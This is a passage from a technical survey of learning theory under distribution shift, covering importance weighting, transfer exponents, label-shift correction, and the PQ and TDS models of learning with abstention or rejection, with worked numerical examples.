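With 1,000 predictors, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and a weight ratio of 0.1, the learner needs 2,303 examples instead of 231. Aaronson and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for infinite classes with finite VC dimension, again by replacing ε with ε·r(ε) in the i.i.d. bound.

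The learner needs no test inputs and no change of method. It returns any predictor that fits the training data, and the weight ratio affects only how much training data it needs. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, calls such learners conservative and remarks that theorems about them describe when domain adaptation is unnecessary.

Because the definition ignores events with test probability below ε, a few test inputs may be new. Suppose that 1 per cent of test inputs never occur in training and that the rest have a ratio of at least 0.1 everywhere. If an event has test probability 0.05, at least 0.04 of that falls on inputs that occur in training, so its training probability is at least 0.004 and its weight ratio is at least 0.08. The required sample grows only from 2,303 to 2,879. But if 5 per cent of test inputs are new, r(0.05) is 0 and the theorem gives no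 guarantee. Aaronson and colleagues think this happens in most cases of practical interest, so they go on to compare distributions only on the features that sparse predictors use.

### When no predictor in H fits the training data

If the ratio is at least r for every individual input, then err_P(h) ≤ err_Q(h)/r for every predictor h. This bound is useful when the learner can make the training error arbitrarily small. Ben-David points out that it can become meaningless when the training error has a lower limit above zero. For example, with r = 0.1 and a lowest possible training error of 0.1, the bound is 1.

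Redko and colleagues describe an example showing that the problem goes beyond a loose bound. Three inputs lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, each with training probability 1/3. The outer two have label 1 and the middle one has label 0. H consists of linear classifiers, which cut the line at one point and give each side a single label, so none of them is right on all three inputs. At test time, half of the inputs are at 0, and the other half are either all at −1 or all at 1.

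The ratio is at least 2/3 everywhere, and in either case some linear classifier makes no test errors. But every linear classifier is wrong on at least one of the three inputs, so it errs at least half the time in at least one of the two cases. A learner that must return a member of H cannot tell from training data which outer input will appear at test time, though a few unlabelled test inputs would reveal it. A learner that may return any predictor can avoid this problem by memorising the three labels.

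### Importance weighting

A learner that knows how the input distribution has changed can correct for it by giving each training example the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) and minimising the weighted training error. This method, called importance weighting, gives an unbiased estimate of the test error, one that is right on average. Input x contributes Q(x) × w(x) × (the probability that h errs at x) to the average weighted error, which is also its contribution to the test error because Q(x) × w(x) = P(x). The argument requires covariate shift, so that h errs at x equally often in both distributions, and Q(x) must be positive wherever P(x) is.

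For example, suppose older patients are 5 per cent of a hospital's training data and 50 per cent of its test data. A predictor errs on 20 per cent of older patients and 2 per cent of younger ones, so its training error is 2.9 per cent and its test error is 11 per cent. Older patients have weight 0.5/0.05 = 10 and younger ones have weight 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53. The weighted training error is 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.53 ≈ 0.11, which equals the test error.

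Weighting increases the variance of the estimate. The average square of the weighted error on one example is Σ P(x)·w(x) over the inputs on which h errs, so large weights on those inputs make the estimate vary widely. In the hospital example, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points with 1,000 training examples, compared with 1.0 with 1,000 labelled test examples. Matching the accuracy of the estimate from test examples would take about ten times as many training examples.

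If older patients were only 0.5 per cent of the training data, each would have a weight of 100. A sample of 1,000 would contain about five of them, and each one the predictor got wrong would add 10 percentage points to the estimated error. The standard error would also be about 10 percentage points, nearly as large as the test error the learner is trying to estimate.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also objects that importance weighting cannot be used when the training data do not cover the test inputs, as is typical in many high-dimensional problems.

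The learner must usually estimate the weights too. *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (2019) gives a rate of order √(d/n) for n examples and a class of VC dimension d, if the learner estimates the weights well enough and the variance of the weighted loss is bounded. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) derives sample sizes for problems with unbounded weights. Both results need assumptions that make the weights possible to estimate, and without those assumptions the required sample sizes can become enormous.

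### A lower bound that grows with the number of possible inputs

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, proved that sample sizes can grow without limit even when the two distributions are closely related and H is tiny. Let there be N possible inputs, and let H contain only "always 0" and "always 1". The learner knows that covariate shift holds, that every input has at least half as much probability in training as in the test, that the discrepancy is 0, and that one of the two predictors is right on every test input. Redko and colleagues give the exact bound. If ε + δ < 1/2, no learner succeeds on all such problems when its training and test samples together contain fewer than

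√((1 − 2(ε + δ))·N)

inputs. With a trillion possible inputs, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 938,000, although a single labelled test example would be enough.

The square root comes from the chance that the same input appears in both samples. Suppose a random half of the N inputs have label 1 and the rest have label 0. Training inputs are drawn uniformly from all N, while test inputs are drawn uniformly from one of the halves. Every test input is then half as likely in training as in testing, and the discrepancy is 0 because the two predictors in H disagree on every input.

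The learner only has to find out which half the test inputs come from, but it gets almost no evidence about this until a test input matches a labelled training input. With 100,000 inputs in each sample and a trillion possible inputs, the expected number of matches is 10¹⁰/10¹² = 0.01, so about 99 per cent of the time the learner can do little better than guess.

The realisable theorem assumes that H contains a predictor that is right on both the training and test inputs. The lower bound weakens this assumption, requiring only a predictor that is right on the test inputs. In the example above, both constant predictors err on half of the training data, so the joint error λ is 1/2, and fitting the training data does not help to choose between them.

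Coverage still helps, because the learner here succeeds once its samples are large enough to overlap, whereas no amount of data was enough for the odd and even points of the previous section. But the required sample size depends on N. For an infinite set of inputs, no fixed sample size works for every such pair of distributions, so this relation does not suffice in the sense defined in the first section.

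Unlabelled test inputs can replace most of the labelled examples. In the example with a trillion inputs, 1,000 labelled training examples and 5 billion unlabelled test inputs share about five inputs, with a 0.7 per cent chance of sharing none. The label of any one shared input is enough to identify the right predictor. Ben-David and Urner show that in some settings the number of labelled examples needed can fall to the usual dependence on VC dimension, with a total sample size that almost matches the lower bound. This helps where labels are expensive, but the total remains very large.

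Similar inputs usually have the same label, so a learner may not need exact coincidences, but this smoothness helps only in low dimensions. Suppose that inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube and that two inputs with different labels are always at least 1/L apart. Redko and colleagues report a version of the lower bound for this case, with (L + 1)^d in place of N. For L = 3 and d = 20, the learner needs about 984,000 inputs.

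Ben-David presents a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each test input the label of the closest training example. The rule needs no test inputs for training, but the part of its error bound that depends on the sample size m falls only as m^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of input dimensions. In 20 dimensions, halving that part takes about two million (2²¹) times as many examples.

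*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that such hard cases do not rule out domain adaptation in general. It proves that an efficiently PAC-learnable problem remains learnable after a bounded covariate shift, although the learner may need orders of magnitude more data. The two results are compatible because this theorem assumes that the learner can already solve the problem on the training distribution, whereas in the example with two constant predictors, H contains no good solution for that distribution.

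### Hardness on average

Such a lower bound concerns the worst problem in a class, which may be rare. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead assume a known probability distribution over problems, each consisting of a training distribution, a test distribution and a labelling rule. The best possible learner computes how probable each rule is given the data and assigns each test input its most probable label. Its remaining error measures how hard the problem is.

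The threshold example from the first section shows how this changes the answer. Its training inputs are all below 0.5 and labelled 0, and its test inputs are above 0.5. If every threshold between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, those from 0.5 to 1 remain equally likely after any amount of training data. The best learner puts its threshold at 0.75. It mislabels 25 per cent of test inputs on average and 50 per cent in the worst case.

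Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error based on the average entropy of the test labels given the data, which measures how uncertain those labels remain. In this example the entropy is 0.72 bits and the lower bound is about 19 per cent, reasonably close to the true error of 25 per cent. Their approach keeps rare cases from determining the conclusion, but it depends on the assumed distribution over problems. It also doesn't protect a user whose problem is one of the hard ones.

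### Transfer exponents

A weight ratio compares the two distributions on every event, including events that make no difference to any predictor in H. Hanneke and Kpotufe, in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2019), compare errors instead. Let exc_Q(h) be the excess training error of h, which is its training error minus the smallest in H, and let exc_P(h) be the same quantity for the test distribution. A number ρ > 0 is a transfer exponent if there is a constant C such that

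exc_P(h)^ρ ≤ C·exc_Q(h) for every h in H.

With C = 1 and an excess training error of 1 per cent, the excess test error is at most 1 per cent if ρ = 1 and at most 10 per cent if ρ = 2. With a larger exponent, the learner has to fit the training distribution much more precisely to do well on the test distribution.

The learner has n_Q labelled training examples and n_P labelled test examples, and H has VC dimension d. Hanneke and Kpotufe assume that the best predictor for the training distribution is also best for the test distribution. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the excess test error they achieve is the smaller of

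(d/n_Q)^(1/((2 − β_Q)ρ)) and (d/n_P)^(1/(2 − β_P)).

Each β describes the label noise in one distribution, from 0 when the noise is unrestricted to 1 when there is little. They also prove that no learner can improve on this rate in general, for ρ ≥ 1 and β below 1. If the training and test distributions have different best predictors, the guarantee has an extra term for the excess test error of the best training predictor.

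When both distributions are equally noisy, n_Q training labels are about as useful as d·(n_Q/d)^(1/ρ) test labels. For d = 10, a million training labels are as useful as a million test labels if ρ = 1, about 3,200 if ρ = 2 and about 460 if ρ = 3. The learner does not have to know ρ, because it can minimise training error among the predictors whose error on the labelled test examples is not significantly worse than the best.

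A learner can generalise even when training and test inputs do not overlap, and density ratios do not capture this. Suppose H consists of linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, and training and test inputs are spread evenly over two spheres of different radii centred at the origin. No input occurs in both distributions, so the weight ratio is 0. But such a classifier labels an input only by its direction from the origin, so its error is the same on both spheres, and ρ = 1 with C = 1.

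The exponent also describes problems in which training examples become scarce near the decision boundary. Suppose the correct threshold is 0, the test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the training inputs have density proportional to x. A predictor with threshold t then has test error t and training error t², so ρ = 2. The ratio for a single input falls to 0 at the boundary, and r(ε) = ε, so the realisable theorem gives a sample size of order 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Here the exponent measures how quickly the weight ratio shrinks as the target error ε decreases.

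Swapping the two distributions can change the exponent, but not the discrepancy of the previous section. If training inputs are concentrated near the boundary, ρ can be below 1, and a training example is then more informative than a test example. The discrepancy can also overstate how hard a shift is. With training inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2, test inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a correct threshold of 1/2, the discrepancy for threshold predictors is 1/2. Yet no threshold's test error is more than twice its training error, so ρ = 1.

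The definition must hold for every predictor in H. Dong and colleagues object that the resulting bounds are too pessimistic because they reflect the worst predictor in H. The exponent also depends on test labels, so it cannot be confirmed from unlabelled inputs alone. Hanneke and Kpotufe define a second exponent that compares only how often predictors disagree with the best one, which is better suited to decisions based on unlabelled data.

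Kpotufe's *Some Recent Insights on Transfer Learning* uses a related exponent γ for learners that rely on nearby examples instead of a fixed class of finite VC dimension. For every ball of radius r around a test input, the training probability must be at least a constant times r^γ times the test probability. If training inputs fill a square and test inputs lie on a line through it, γ is 1, even though a training input almost never falls exactly on the line.

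In this setting, even complete knowledge of both input distributions improves the error rate only by a constant factor. This is consistent with what Ben-David and Urner found about unlabelled data. Their learner has to choose one predictor for the whole test region, so it must find out where the region is, whereas a nearest-neighbour method can treat each test input separately.

The 2019 rate is the better of the rates that the training and test samples achieve separately, so combining them gains at most a constant factor. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, show that this is a limitation of the exponent and similar measures, and that combining the samples gains much more in some problems. Suppose that one predictor recognises an object by its shape and another by the background, and that both are perfect in training, so the training data cannot be used to choose between them.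 A small labelled test sample can rule out the background predictor, and the large training sample can then be used to determine the details of the shape predictor.

They characterise exactly when such gains exist. There are none when both the loss and the class are convex, as in linear regression. Pooling the two samples can be suboptimal in either situation, and so can fine-tuning, which trains on the training distribution first and then on the test distribution. Their procedure comes close to the best rate in both situations without knowing how the distributions are related, but it is mostly of theoretical interest so far.

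### Label shift

Under label shift, a modest amount of unlabelled test data is enough, because the learner has to estimate only the new share of each label. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1 per cent of patients have the disease. During an outbreak, it classifies 5 per cent of patients as positive. The learner can estimate the new share of pneumonia patients from that figure by correcting for the classifier's mistakes.

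Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2, both measured on held-out training data. These rates stay the same under label shift, because they depend only on the inputs within each label. If the new share of positives is p, the classifier labels a fraction 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) of test inputs positive. If it labels 34 per cent positive, then

p = (0.34 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.2,

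so 20 per cent of the test inputs are really positive. If half of the training examples were positive, positives now have weight 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and negatives 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the learner can retrain with these weights. With k labels, the same reasoning gives k linear equations. Their coefficients form the confusion matrix, which records how often each true label occurs together with each predicted one.

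Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true shares under three conditions. The distribution of inputs within each label must not change, every label in the test data must also occur in training, and the classifier's confusion matrix must be invertible. The classifier can otherwise be inaccurate or biased.

The learner can check the third condition on training data, but a matrix that is only just invertible magnifies sampling errors. In the example, the calculation divides any error in the observed 34 per cent by 0.7, the difference between the true and false positive rates. With 1,000 test inputs, the standard error of the estimated share is about 2 percentage points if the two rates are known exactly. With rates of 0.5 and 0.45, the divisor is 0.05 and the standard error is about 32 points, too large for the estimate to be useful. If the two rates are equal, the predictions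 carry no information about p.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this method with two alternatives. One adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards 1, their value when nothing has shifted. The other chooses the weights by maximum likelihood, using the classifier's predicted probabilities in place of the true ones.

A violation of the first condition can go unnoticed. If the disease becomes milder and the true positive rate falls to 0.6, the classifier labels 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 28 per cent of inputs positive. The correction then gives a share of 11 per cent instead of the true 20 per cent. Sampling noise aside, only a result below 0 or above 1 would reveal the error.

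Assuming the wrong kind of shift also changes the answer. In the original example, 82 per cent of positive predictions and 11 per cent of negative ones were actually positive cases in training. Under a covariate shift in the classifier's output, those percentages would stay the same, and the new share of positives would be 0.34 × 0.82 + 0.66 × 0.11, or about 35 per cent. Under label shift, the share is 20 per cent, and only 53 per cent of positive predictions are correct.

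The observed 34 per cent fits both assumptions, so choosing between them requires knowing how the data arise. Lipton and colleagues consider label shift reasonable when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. They associate covariate shift with predicting effects from their causes.

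## Any test distribution, if the learner may abstain

The guarantees in the last two sections require the test distribution to be either nearly indistinguishable from the training distribution using H or covered by the training data. A learner that may decline to answer can have a guarantee for every test distribution, as long as a single rule in H labels both the training and the test inputs. The learner can abstain on individual inputs (PQ learning) or reject the whole test set (TDS learning).

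### What each model requires

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced PQ learning. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and it returns a predictor h together with a set S of inputs on which it answers. For every training distribution Q, every test distribution P and every correct rule in H, two conditions must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

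- A random test input lies in S and has the wrong label under h with probability at most ε.
- A random training input lies outside S with probability at most ε.

The name comes from the paper's notation, which uses P for the training distribution and Q for the test distribution, the reverse of the notation here.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, introduced TDS learning. The learner sees the same data but either rejects or accepts, and if it accepts it returns a predictor that answers everywhere. Its two conditions must also hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

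- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its predictor has test error at most ε.
- Completeness: if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

For example, let the correct threshold be 0.7, with training inputs spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and test inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, so every training label is 0. A PQ learner can answer 0 up to about 0.5 and abstain above that. It then makes no errors and abstains on almost no training inputs, but it abstains on about half of the test inputs.

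A TDS learner has to reject this test set. The thresholds 0.5 and 1 both fit the training data, but they disagree on half of the test inputs. Any predictor is therefore wrong on at least a quarter of the test inputs under at least one of the two thresholds. By soundness, the learner accepts with probability at most 2δ when ε is below 1/4.

PQ learning limits how often the learner may abstain on training inputs. Without any limit on abstention, the learner could meet the error condition by never answering. Users care about test inputs, but no learner can be guaranteed to answer most of them if they may all lie where training gave no information.

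For thresholds, a PQ learner could use the training data alone to decide where to abstain, by abstaining between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. Intervals are harder. Suppose training inputs cover the range from 0 to 1 and all have label 0, while the correct rule outputs 1 on a tiny interval between two neighbouring training inputs. The learner has to answer in most such gaps, because it may abstain on only a fraction ε of training inputs. If every test input falls inside the tiny interval, a learner that answers 0 there is always wrong. A learner that also sees the unlabelled test inputs can avoid this error, because it can detect that they cluster densely in one gap and abstain there.

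### Abstaining where equally good predictors disagree

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a predictor h in H that fits all n training examples. It then searches H for a predictor c that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the n test inputs as possible. Both predictors fit the training data equally well, so the learner abstains wherever they disagree. It repeats the search on the inputs it still answers, and stops when no such c disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs.

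In the threshold example, suppose h has threshold 0.75. The search may first return the threshold 0.5, so the learner abstains between 0.5 and 0.75. The next search returns 1, so the learner also abstains between 0.75 and 1. A third search finds almost no disagreement, and the algorithm stops.

The error bound holds because the correct rule is one of the candidates in the search. It agrees with h on all training examples, so when the algorithm stops, the two disagree on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs that still get an answer. The learner never abstains on a training example. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and few members of H define the region where the learner abstains. That region is therefore simple enough for a VC argument to imply that abstention is also rare on new inputs from the training distribution.

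With n training examples, n test inputs and a class of VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the test error is at most 2ε* and the abstention rate on training inputs at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For thresholds and δ = 0.01, 10,000 examples of each kind guarantee a test error of at most 19 per cent and an abstention rate of at most 9.5 per cent. A million of each reduce these bounds to about 2.2 and 1.1 per cent. The learner can also lower one rate by accepting a higher value of the other. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it can choose any ε and have test error ε and abstention rate d/(nε).

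These rates fall as 1/√n, whereas the i.i.d. error bound for realisable learning falls as 1/n. The slower rate is unavoidable in general. For every d, there are a class of VC dimension d and a pair of distributions such that, for any learner, the two rates add up to at least a constant times √(d/n) on average under some correct rule. This bound holds even if the learner knows both input distributions, so extra unlabelled test inputs do not help.

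Test inputs need not come from any distribution. In a second version of the theorem, an adversary who knows h, the training data and the algorithm may replace any of the test inputs. For example, a spammer could find one image that the predictor gets wrong and submit thousands of near-copies. The bound on errors still holds, because the learner chooses S after seeing the altered test set. Waiting to choose S requires test inputs to arrive in batches, or a setting where a late warning is still useful, such as a daily check for offensive images.

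Goldwasser and colleagues tried this on images of eight lower-case letters. Half of their adversarial test set consisted of slightly altered copies of images that a classifier had misclassified. A simple variant of the algorithm, which trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images, had low error and a low abstention rate on training images. An established method that decides when to abstain without seeing test inputs erred on all the adversarial images, although it did very well when the new images were capital letters.

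The algorithm's weakness is computational. For each search, it builds an artificial data set containing n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled as h labels them, and one copy of each remaining test input, given the opposite label to h's. It then takes as c a predictor in H that makes the fewest errors on this set. Usually no predictor in H fits the set perfectly, so the algorithm needs an oracle that exactly minimises error on arbitrary labels, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes.

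### Errors and abstention when no predictor is perfect

If no predictor in H is right on both distributions, a PQ learner cannot make both its abstention rate on training inputs and its error rate on test inputs arbitrarily small. Suppose every training label is 0, and 20 regions each contain 1 per cent of the training inputs and 5 per cent of the test inputs. The test labels are all 1 in one unknown region and 0 elsewhere. H contains "always 0" and, for each region, a predictor that outputs 1 only there. The joint error λ is 0.01. A learner that abstains on at most 10 per cent of training inputs must answer in at least half of these regions. If it answers 0 in the region that changed, it errs on 5 per cent of test inputs.

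In general, a learner that abstains at rate η on training inputs cannot guarantee a test error below order λ/η, even with unlimited data. Choosing η to balance abstention against test error makes both of order √λ. If λ is 1 per cent, √λ is 10 per cent, so a small departure from realisability can lead to much larger rates of error and abstention. Goldwasser and colleagues show that Rejectron nearly achieves this square-root rate when the learner knows how well the best predictor does.

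### Reliable learning and the difficulty of conjunctions

In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) showed that PQ learning does not need a full error-minimisation oracle. They proved PQ learning equivalent to reliable agnostic learning, a problem with arbitrary labels but no shift. A positive reliable learner must return a predictor that has a false positive rate of at most ε and misses only slightly more positives than the best predictor in H with no false positives. This suits a spam filter that must almost never delete genuine mail. Full reliable learning also requires the same guarantee with false positives and false negatives swapped.

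Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first trains an ordinary predictor c and separates the inputs that c labels 0 from those it labels 1. Among the inputs that c labels 0, the algorithm mixes training examples, which keep their labels, with test inputs, which it labels 1. A positive reliable learner then looks for a region that contains many of these test inputs and almost no training examples with label 0. The algorithm abstains in that region and repeats the search. It treats the inputs that c labels 1 in the same way, with the labels reversed.

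The correct rule has no false positives on this mixture, because every test input in it has the artificial label 1 and every training input has its correct label. The reliable learner can therefore find a region to remove as long as there are many remaining test inputs on which the correct rule outputs 1, which are exactly the ones c gets wrong. In the threshold example, c may be "always 0". The reliable learner then returns a threshold near 0.5, and one round is enough.

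The algorithm must split the inputs by predicted label. Suppose the training inputs are two opposite points, u and −u, and the test inputs also include another opposite pair, v and −v. H contains the linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. The label of u does not determine the label of v, so the learner should abstain on v and −v. But no boundary through the origin puts u and −u on one side and v and −v on the other. Among the inputs that c labels 1, there is only one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate these two points.

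Conversely, a PQ learner can be used to learn reliably from noisy data. The examples with label 0 become its training data, and those with label 1 become its unlabelled test inputs. A predictor with no false positives labels every training example correctly, so it can serve as the PQ learner's correct rule. The final predictor outputs 1 wherever the PQ learner outputs 1 or abstains. It has few false positives because the PQ learner can be made accurate on training inputs and rarely abstains on them.

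This equivalence puts PQ learning between PAC learning and agnostic learning in difficulty. Parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, suggest that PQ learning is easier than agnostic learning. A PQ learner can label any input that is a bitwise sum, modulo 2, of training inputs, because its label is the sum modulo 2 of their labels, and can abstain on all other inputs. For example, the label of 101 is the sum modulo 2 of the labels of 110 and 011. An agnostic learner must also handle noisy labels, and no efficient method is known for learning parities from them. Several cryptographic systems depend on this problem being hard.

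Conjunctions are evidence that PQ learning is harder than PAC learning. A conjunction outputs 1 if all of certain bits are 1, and conjunctions are easy to PAC learn. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) outputs 1 if at least one of several conjunctions does. None of these conjunctions has false positives on data labelled by the formula, and if there are s of them, at least one outputs 1 on at least a fraction 1/s of the positives. A reliable learner for conjunctions would therefore be a weak learner for DNF formulas, which boosting would turn into a strong one. Whether an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas exists has been open since Valiant's 1984 paper.

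### Certifying a test set by its moments

TDS learning was designed to avoid error-minimisation oracles. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan give polynomial-time or somewhat slower algorithms for several classes when the training inputs have a well-understood distribution such as a Gaussian. They assume nothing about the test distribution.

Their main method compares moments, which are averages of products of input coordinates. A moment's degree is the number of factors in the product. The learner estimates all test moments up to some degree k and rejects if any differs noticeably from its training value. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and predicts with its sign. With d input dimensions, this takes time d^O(k). In the threshold example, the mean is enough to detect the shift, since it is 0.25 in training and 0.5 at test.

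Comparing moments works because the squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If two polynomials are close on training inputs and enough moments match, they are also close on test inputs. But the correct rule f is not a polynomial, so even a polynomial that approximates f well on training inputs might be far from f in a region that is rare in training but contains most test inputs.

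The proof therefore requires two polynomials that sandwich f, one never above it and the other never below it, with a small average squared gap between them on training inputs. Because the training and test moments match, this gap is also small on test inputs, and the fitted polynomial, which is close to the lower polynomial in training, stays close to it at test. Since f lies between the two polynomials, the fitted polynomial is also close to f on test inputs. The smallest degree at which such a pair exists determines the running time.

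| Class | Training inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with boundary through the origin | Log-concave, with equal variance in every direction | Agnostic | Polynomial in d/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Realisable | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform on strings of d bits | Agnostic | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform on strings of d bits | Agnostic | d^Õ(k⁶/ε²) |
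| Decision trees of size s | Uniform on strings of d bits | Agnostic | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

A halfspace is the set of inputs on one side of a linear classifier's boundary, and researchers also use the word for the classifier itself. Log-concave distributions include Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex sets. The tilde in Õ hides logarithmic factors. In the agnostic rows, the test error of an accepted predictor is at most a constant times λ, plus ε.

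For all halfspaces, with d = 100 and ε = 0.05, the faster running time, d^log(1/ε), is about a million and the slower, d^(1/ε²), is 100^400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The learner needs more than moments to get the faster time. If both labels occur in its training sample, it estimates the boundary very accurately and checks that few test inputs fall where halfspaces near its estimate disagree. If only one label occurs, it cannot locate the boundary, but matching moments up to a degree of order log(1/ε) certify that the same label is also right for nearly all test inputs.

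Sandwiching polynomials also give efficient PQ learners for some training distributions. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) uses them to achieve error and abstention rates of order √λ when λ is known, which matches the limit described above.

Some classes take much longer to learn in the TDS model than without shift. One example is the class of monotone functions, which are Boolean functions whose output never changes from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. For uniform training inputs, known PAC learners take time 2^Õ(√d) at a fixed error level, but every TDS learner needs time 2^Ω(d), where Ω(d) means "at least of order d". The same gap holds for convex sets with Gaussian inputs.

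### Why the two models are computationally equivalent

A PQ learner becomes a TDS learner if it rejects the test set whenever it abstains on more than a small fraction of it. If the training and test distributions are the same, the abstention rate is small on both, so the learner accepts. When it accepts, its test error is at most its error on the inputs it answered plus its abstention rate, which is small.

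*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) proves the converse for learners that must work with every training distribution. This is surprising because rejecting a whole test set does not identify which inputs are unfamiliar.

The TDS learner runs first. If it almost always accepts, its predictor has low test error and there is no need to abstain. If it rejects a noticeable fraction of the time, its m test inputs are replaced one at a time with inputs from the training distribution. By completeness, the learner nearly always accepts once all m have been replaced. The probability of acceptance therefore rises by a constant over the m replacements, so at least one replacement must raise it by at least that constant divided by m.

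Fixing the other m − 1 inputs at suitable values, placing a single input in the remaining position and checking whether the learner accepts gives a weak distinguisher. It accepts training inputs more often than test inputs, but the difference may be as small as 1/(1000m), or one in a million for m = 1,000.

Standard boosting would strengthen the distinguisher by running it on reweighted distributions. But the TDS learner might accept on one of those, and its predictor would then have low error only on the reweighted test inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues adapt a different boosting method that splits the input space into regions, using a new weak distinguisher for each split. They stop splitting a region in any of three situations:

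- The TDS learner accepts when its data come only from that region. The PQ learner then uses the predictor it returns.
- The region contains almost no training probability compared with its test probability. The PQ learner abstains.
- The region contains almost no test probability compared with its training probability. The PQ learner gives any answer.

In the threshold example, the inputs can be split into a lower region, up to 0.5, and an upper region above it. The training and test inputs have the same distribution within the lower region, so the TDS learner accepts and returns a predictor that outputs 0. The upper region contains no training inputs, so the PQ learner abstains there.

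If the training probability of each region where the learner abstains is at most ε times its test probability, all these regions together have training probability at most ε. Arbitrary answers likewise affect at most a fraction ε of test inputs, and the accepted predictors add another error of order ε.

The construction takes polynomial time but is far from practical. It uses a constant times m² log(1/ε) levels of splitting, which is about 3 million times that constant for m = 1,000 and ε = 0.05. Using the final predictor also requires running the TDS learner again on new inputs.

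The proof applies the TDS learner to restricted versions of the training distribution, and a Gaussian restricted to a region is no longer Gaussian. It is therefore an open question whether the equivalence holds for a fixed training distribution. For constant-depth circuits and uniform training inputs, researchers know of an efficient TDS learner but no efficient PQ learner, and nobody has proved that the two models differ in this case.

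### Halfspaces and membership queries

The equivalence means that hardness results for PQ learning also apply to TDS learning. If the training distribution can be anything, TDS learning of halfspaces to accuracy ε is at least as hard as PAC learning intersections of order 1/ε halfspaces. No polynomial-time algorithm is known even for intersections of two halfspaces. Assuming a margin, meaning that no input lies very close to the boundary, does not remove the difficulty. Conjunctions are halfspaces with a reasonable margin, and learning them in this model would give a PAC learner for DNF formulas. If these problems are as hard as they seem, efficient learning requires the assumptions about training inputs in the table above.

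Membership queries, in which the learner chooses an input and asks for its correct label, avoid this hardness. In the threshold example, the threshold lies between 0.5 and 1, so the learner can ask about 0.75 and keep halving the interval that contains it. Ten queries shrink that interval to a length of about 0.0005, so the learner can answer nearly every test input.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues prove that halfspaces in any number of dimensions are PQ-learnable in polynomial time with such queries, whatever the training and test distributions. The learner asks for the labels of random Gaussian points, multiplies each point by its label (+1 or −1), and averages the results. This average approaches the direction perpendicular to the boundary. With an accurate estimate of that direction, the learner can correctly label every input far enough from the boundary, and it can recognise those inputs.

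If most training inputs lie close to the boundary, the learner first applies a Forster transform, a linear map followed by rescaling that spreads the points more evenly over all directions. In d dimensions, at least a fraction of order 1/d of the transformed points then lie at a distance of order 1/√d or more from the boundary. The learner classifies those points and repeats the process on the rest. For d = 100 and ε = 0.05, about 1,500 rounds are enough. Apart from a small chance that these steps fail, every answer the learner gives is correct, and it can decide where to abstain without seeing any test inputs.

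The theorem assumes that the learner can query any point. Earlier work proved exponential lower bounds for this kind of error-free learning when the queries must stay within a bounded region. The assumption is reasonable if a computer program supplies the labels, but less so if people do, because a random combination of pixel values may not have a meaningful label.

### How many examples agnostic TDS learning needs

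Stavropoulos characterised the sample size for agnostic TDS learning in November 2026, using his definition in which an accepted predictor must have small shift multiaccuracy error. The answer depends on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. Let predictors output +1 or −1, draw m inputs x₁, …, x_m from the training distribution, and choose m signs σ₁, …, σ_m by tossing fair coins. The Rademacher complexity is

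R_m = average of [max over f in H of |(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σ_m f(x_m))/m|].

If H contains only the two constant predictors, R_m is about 0.08 for m = 100 and shrinks as m grows. If H can label every sample in every possible way, R_m is 1.

If R_m is at most ε, a sample of size m times a polynomial in 1/ε suffices to learn with error of order ε. If R_m is larger than a constant times ε and m is at least of order 1/ε², every learner needs at least order √m examples. This lower bound requires H to contain the constant predictor +1 and the opposite of each of its members. The two bounds can be far apart, but for a given ε each is at most a polynomial in the other.

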